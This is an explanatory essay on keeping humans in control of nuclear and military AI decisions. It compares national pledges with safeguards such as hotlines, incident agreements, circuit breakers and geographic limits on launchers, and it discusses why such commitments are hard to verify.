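Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects their statements, which vary in wording. In May 2026 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. Russia promised that human judgement would play a decisive role. India said only that decisions would stay under human control.

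The pledges are worth having, but they cover the decision about how to respond to a warning, which people already made in 1979 and 1983. The warnings themselves were automatic. The American pledge goes further than most because it also covers the information that reaches the president. A state could keep the other pledges and still give its leader six minutes to approve a recommendation from software that nobody in the room understood.

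The Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and are not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also found that governments do not agree on what terms such as "human control" mean. A definition could start with something countable, such as how many people must agree and how many independent sensors they must have checked.

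### Comparing the safeguards

Hotlines are inexpensive and can correct a misunderstanding, but they take minutes at best. If two systems exchange fire every 30 seconds, they will have done so ten times before most officials could reach a telephone. Hotlines also depend on the other side answering. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Messages drafted in advance save time, and Washington and Moscow agreed on such messages for nuclear incidents in 1976. A similar message for automated systems could report that a weapon fired by mistake and that its owner has switched it off. An attacker could send the same message as a trick, so the sender should back it with a visible action, such as turning its ships away.

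Incident agreements can reduce the behaviour that triggers an automated response. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. States could extend this to drones and agree on approach speeds and distances that their automated systems would not treat as hostile. Such agreements help only when the parties want to avoid a fight, and they do not prevent false alarms that occur when no ship or aircraft is present.

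The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law recommends the stock market's circuit breakers as a model for safeguards on military AI. A military version might return a system to manual control after a set number of automatic shots. This would be dangerous for systems that intercept incoming weapons, because an enemy could fire cheap drones until the automatic defence switched off and then launch its missiles. The breaker should therefore stop only automatic actions against the enemy's forces or territory.

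Geographic limits work even if nobody reacts in time. A launcher with a range of 40 kilometres, placed 60 kilometres from a border, cannot hit the neighbouring country whatever its software does. It also cannot protect the 20 kilometres of the defender's own territory nearest the border.

Requiring a human decision before any strike on another state's territory prevents the most escalation for the least military disadvantage. Defences can still intercept attacks as quickly as they need to, but the two sides can't exchange strikes faster than people decide to launch them. The other side can also assume that a strike was deliberate, which removes one kind of misunderstanding. However, the state loses some chances to hit launchers before they move, and it can no longer threaten an automatic counter-strike.

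Outsiders can't check whether a state is following this rule. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with Soviet missiles, where inspectors could tell a banned type from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No such instrument exists for software, and a crew could change the setting a minute after the inspectors left. A state that wants its rival to believe the promise can combine it with limits on range and position, because a satellite can photograph where a launcher is but not which mode it is in.
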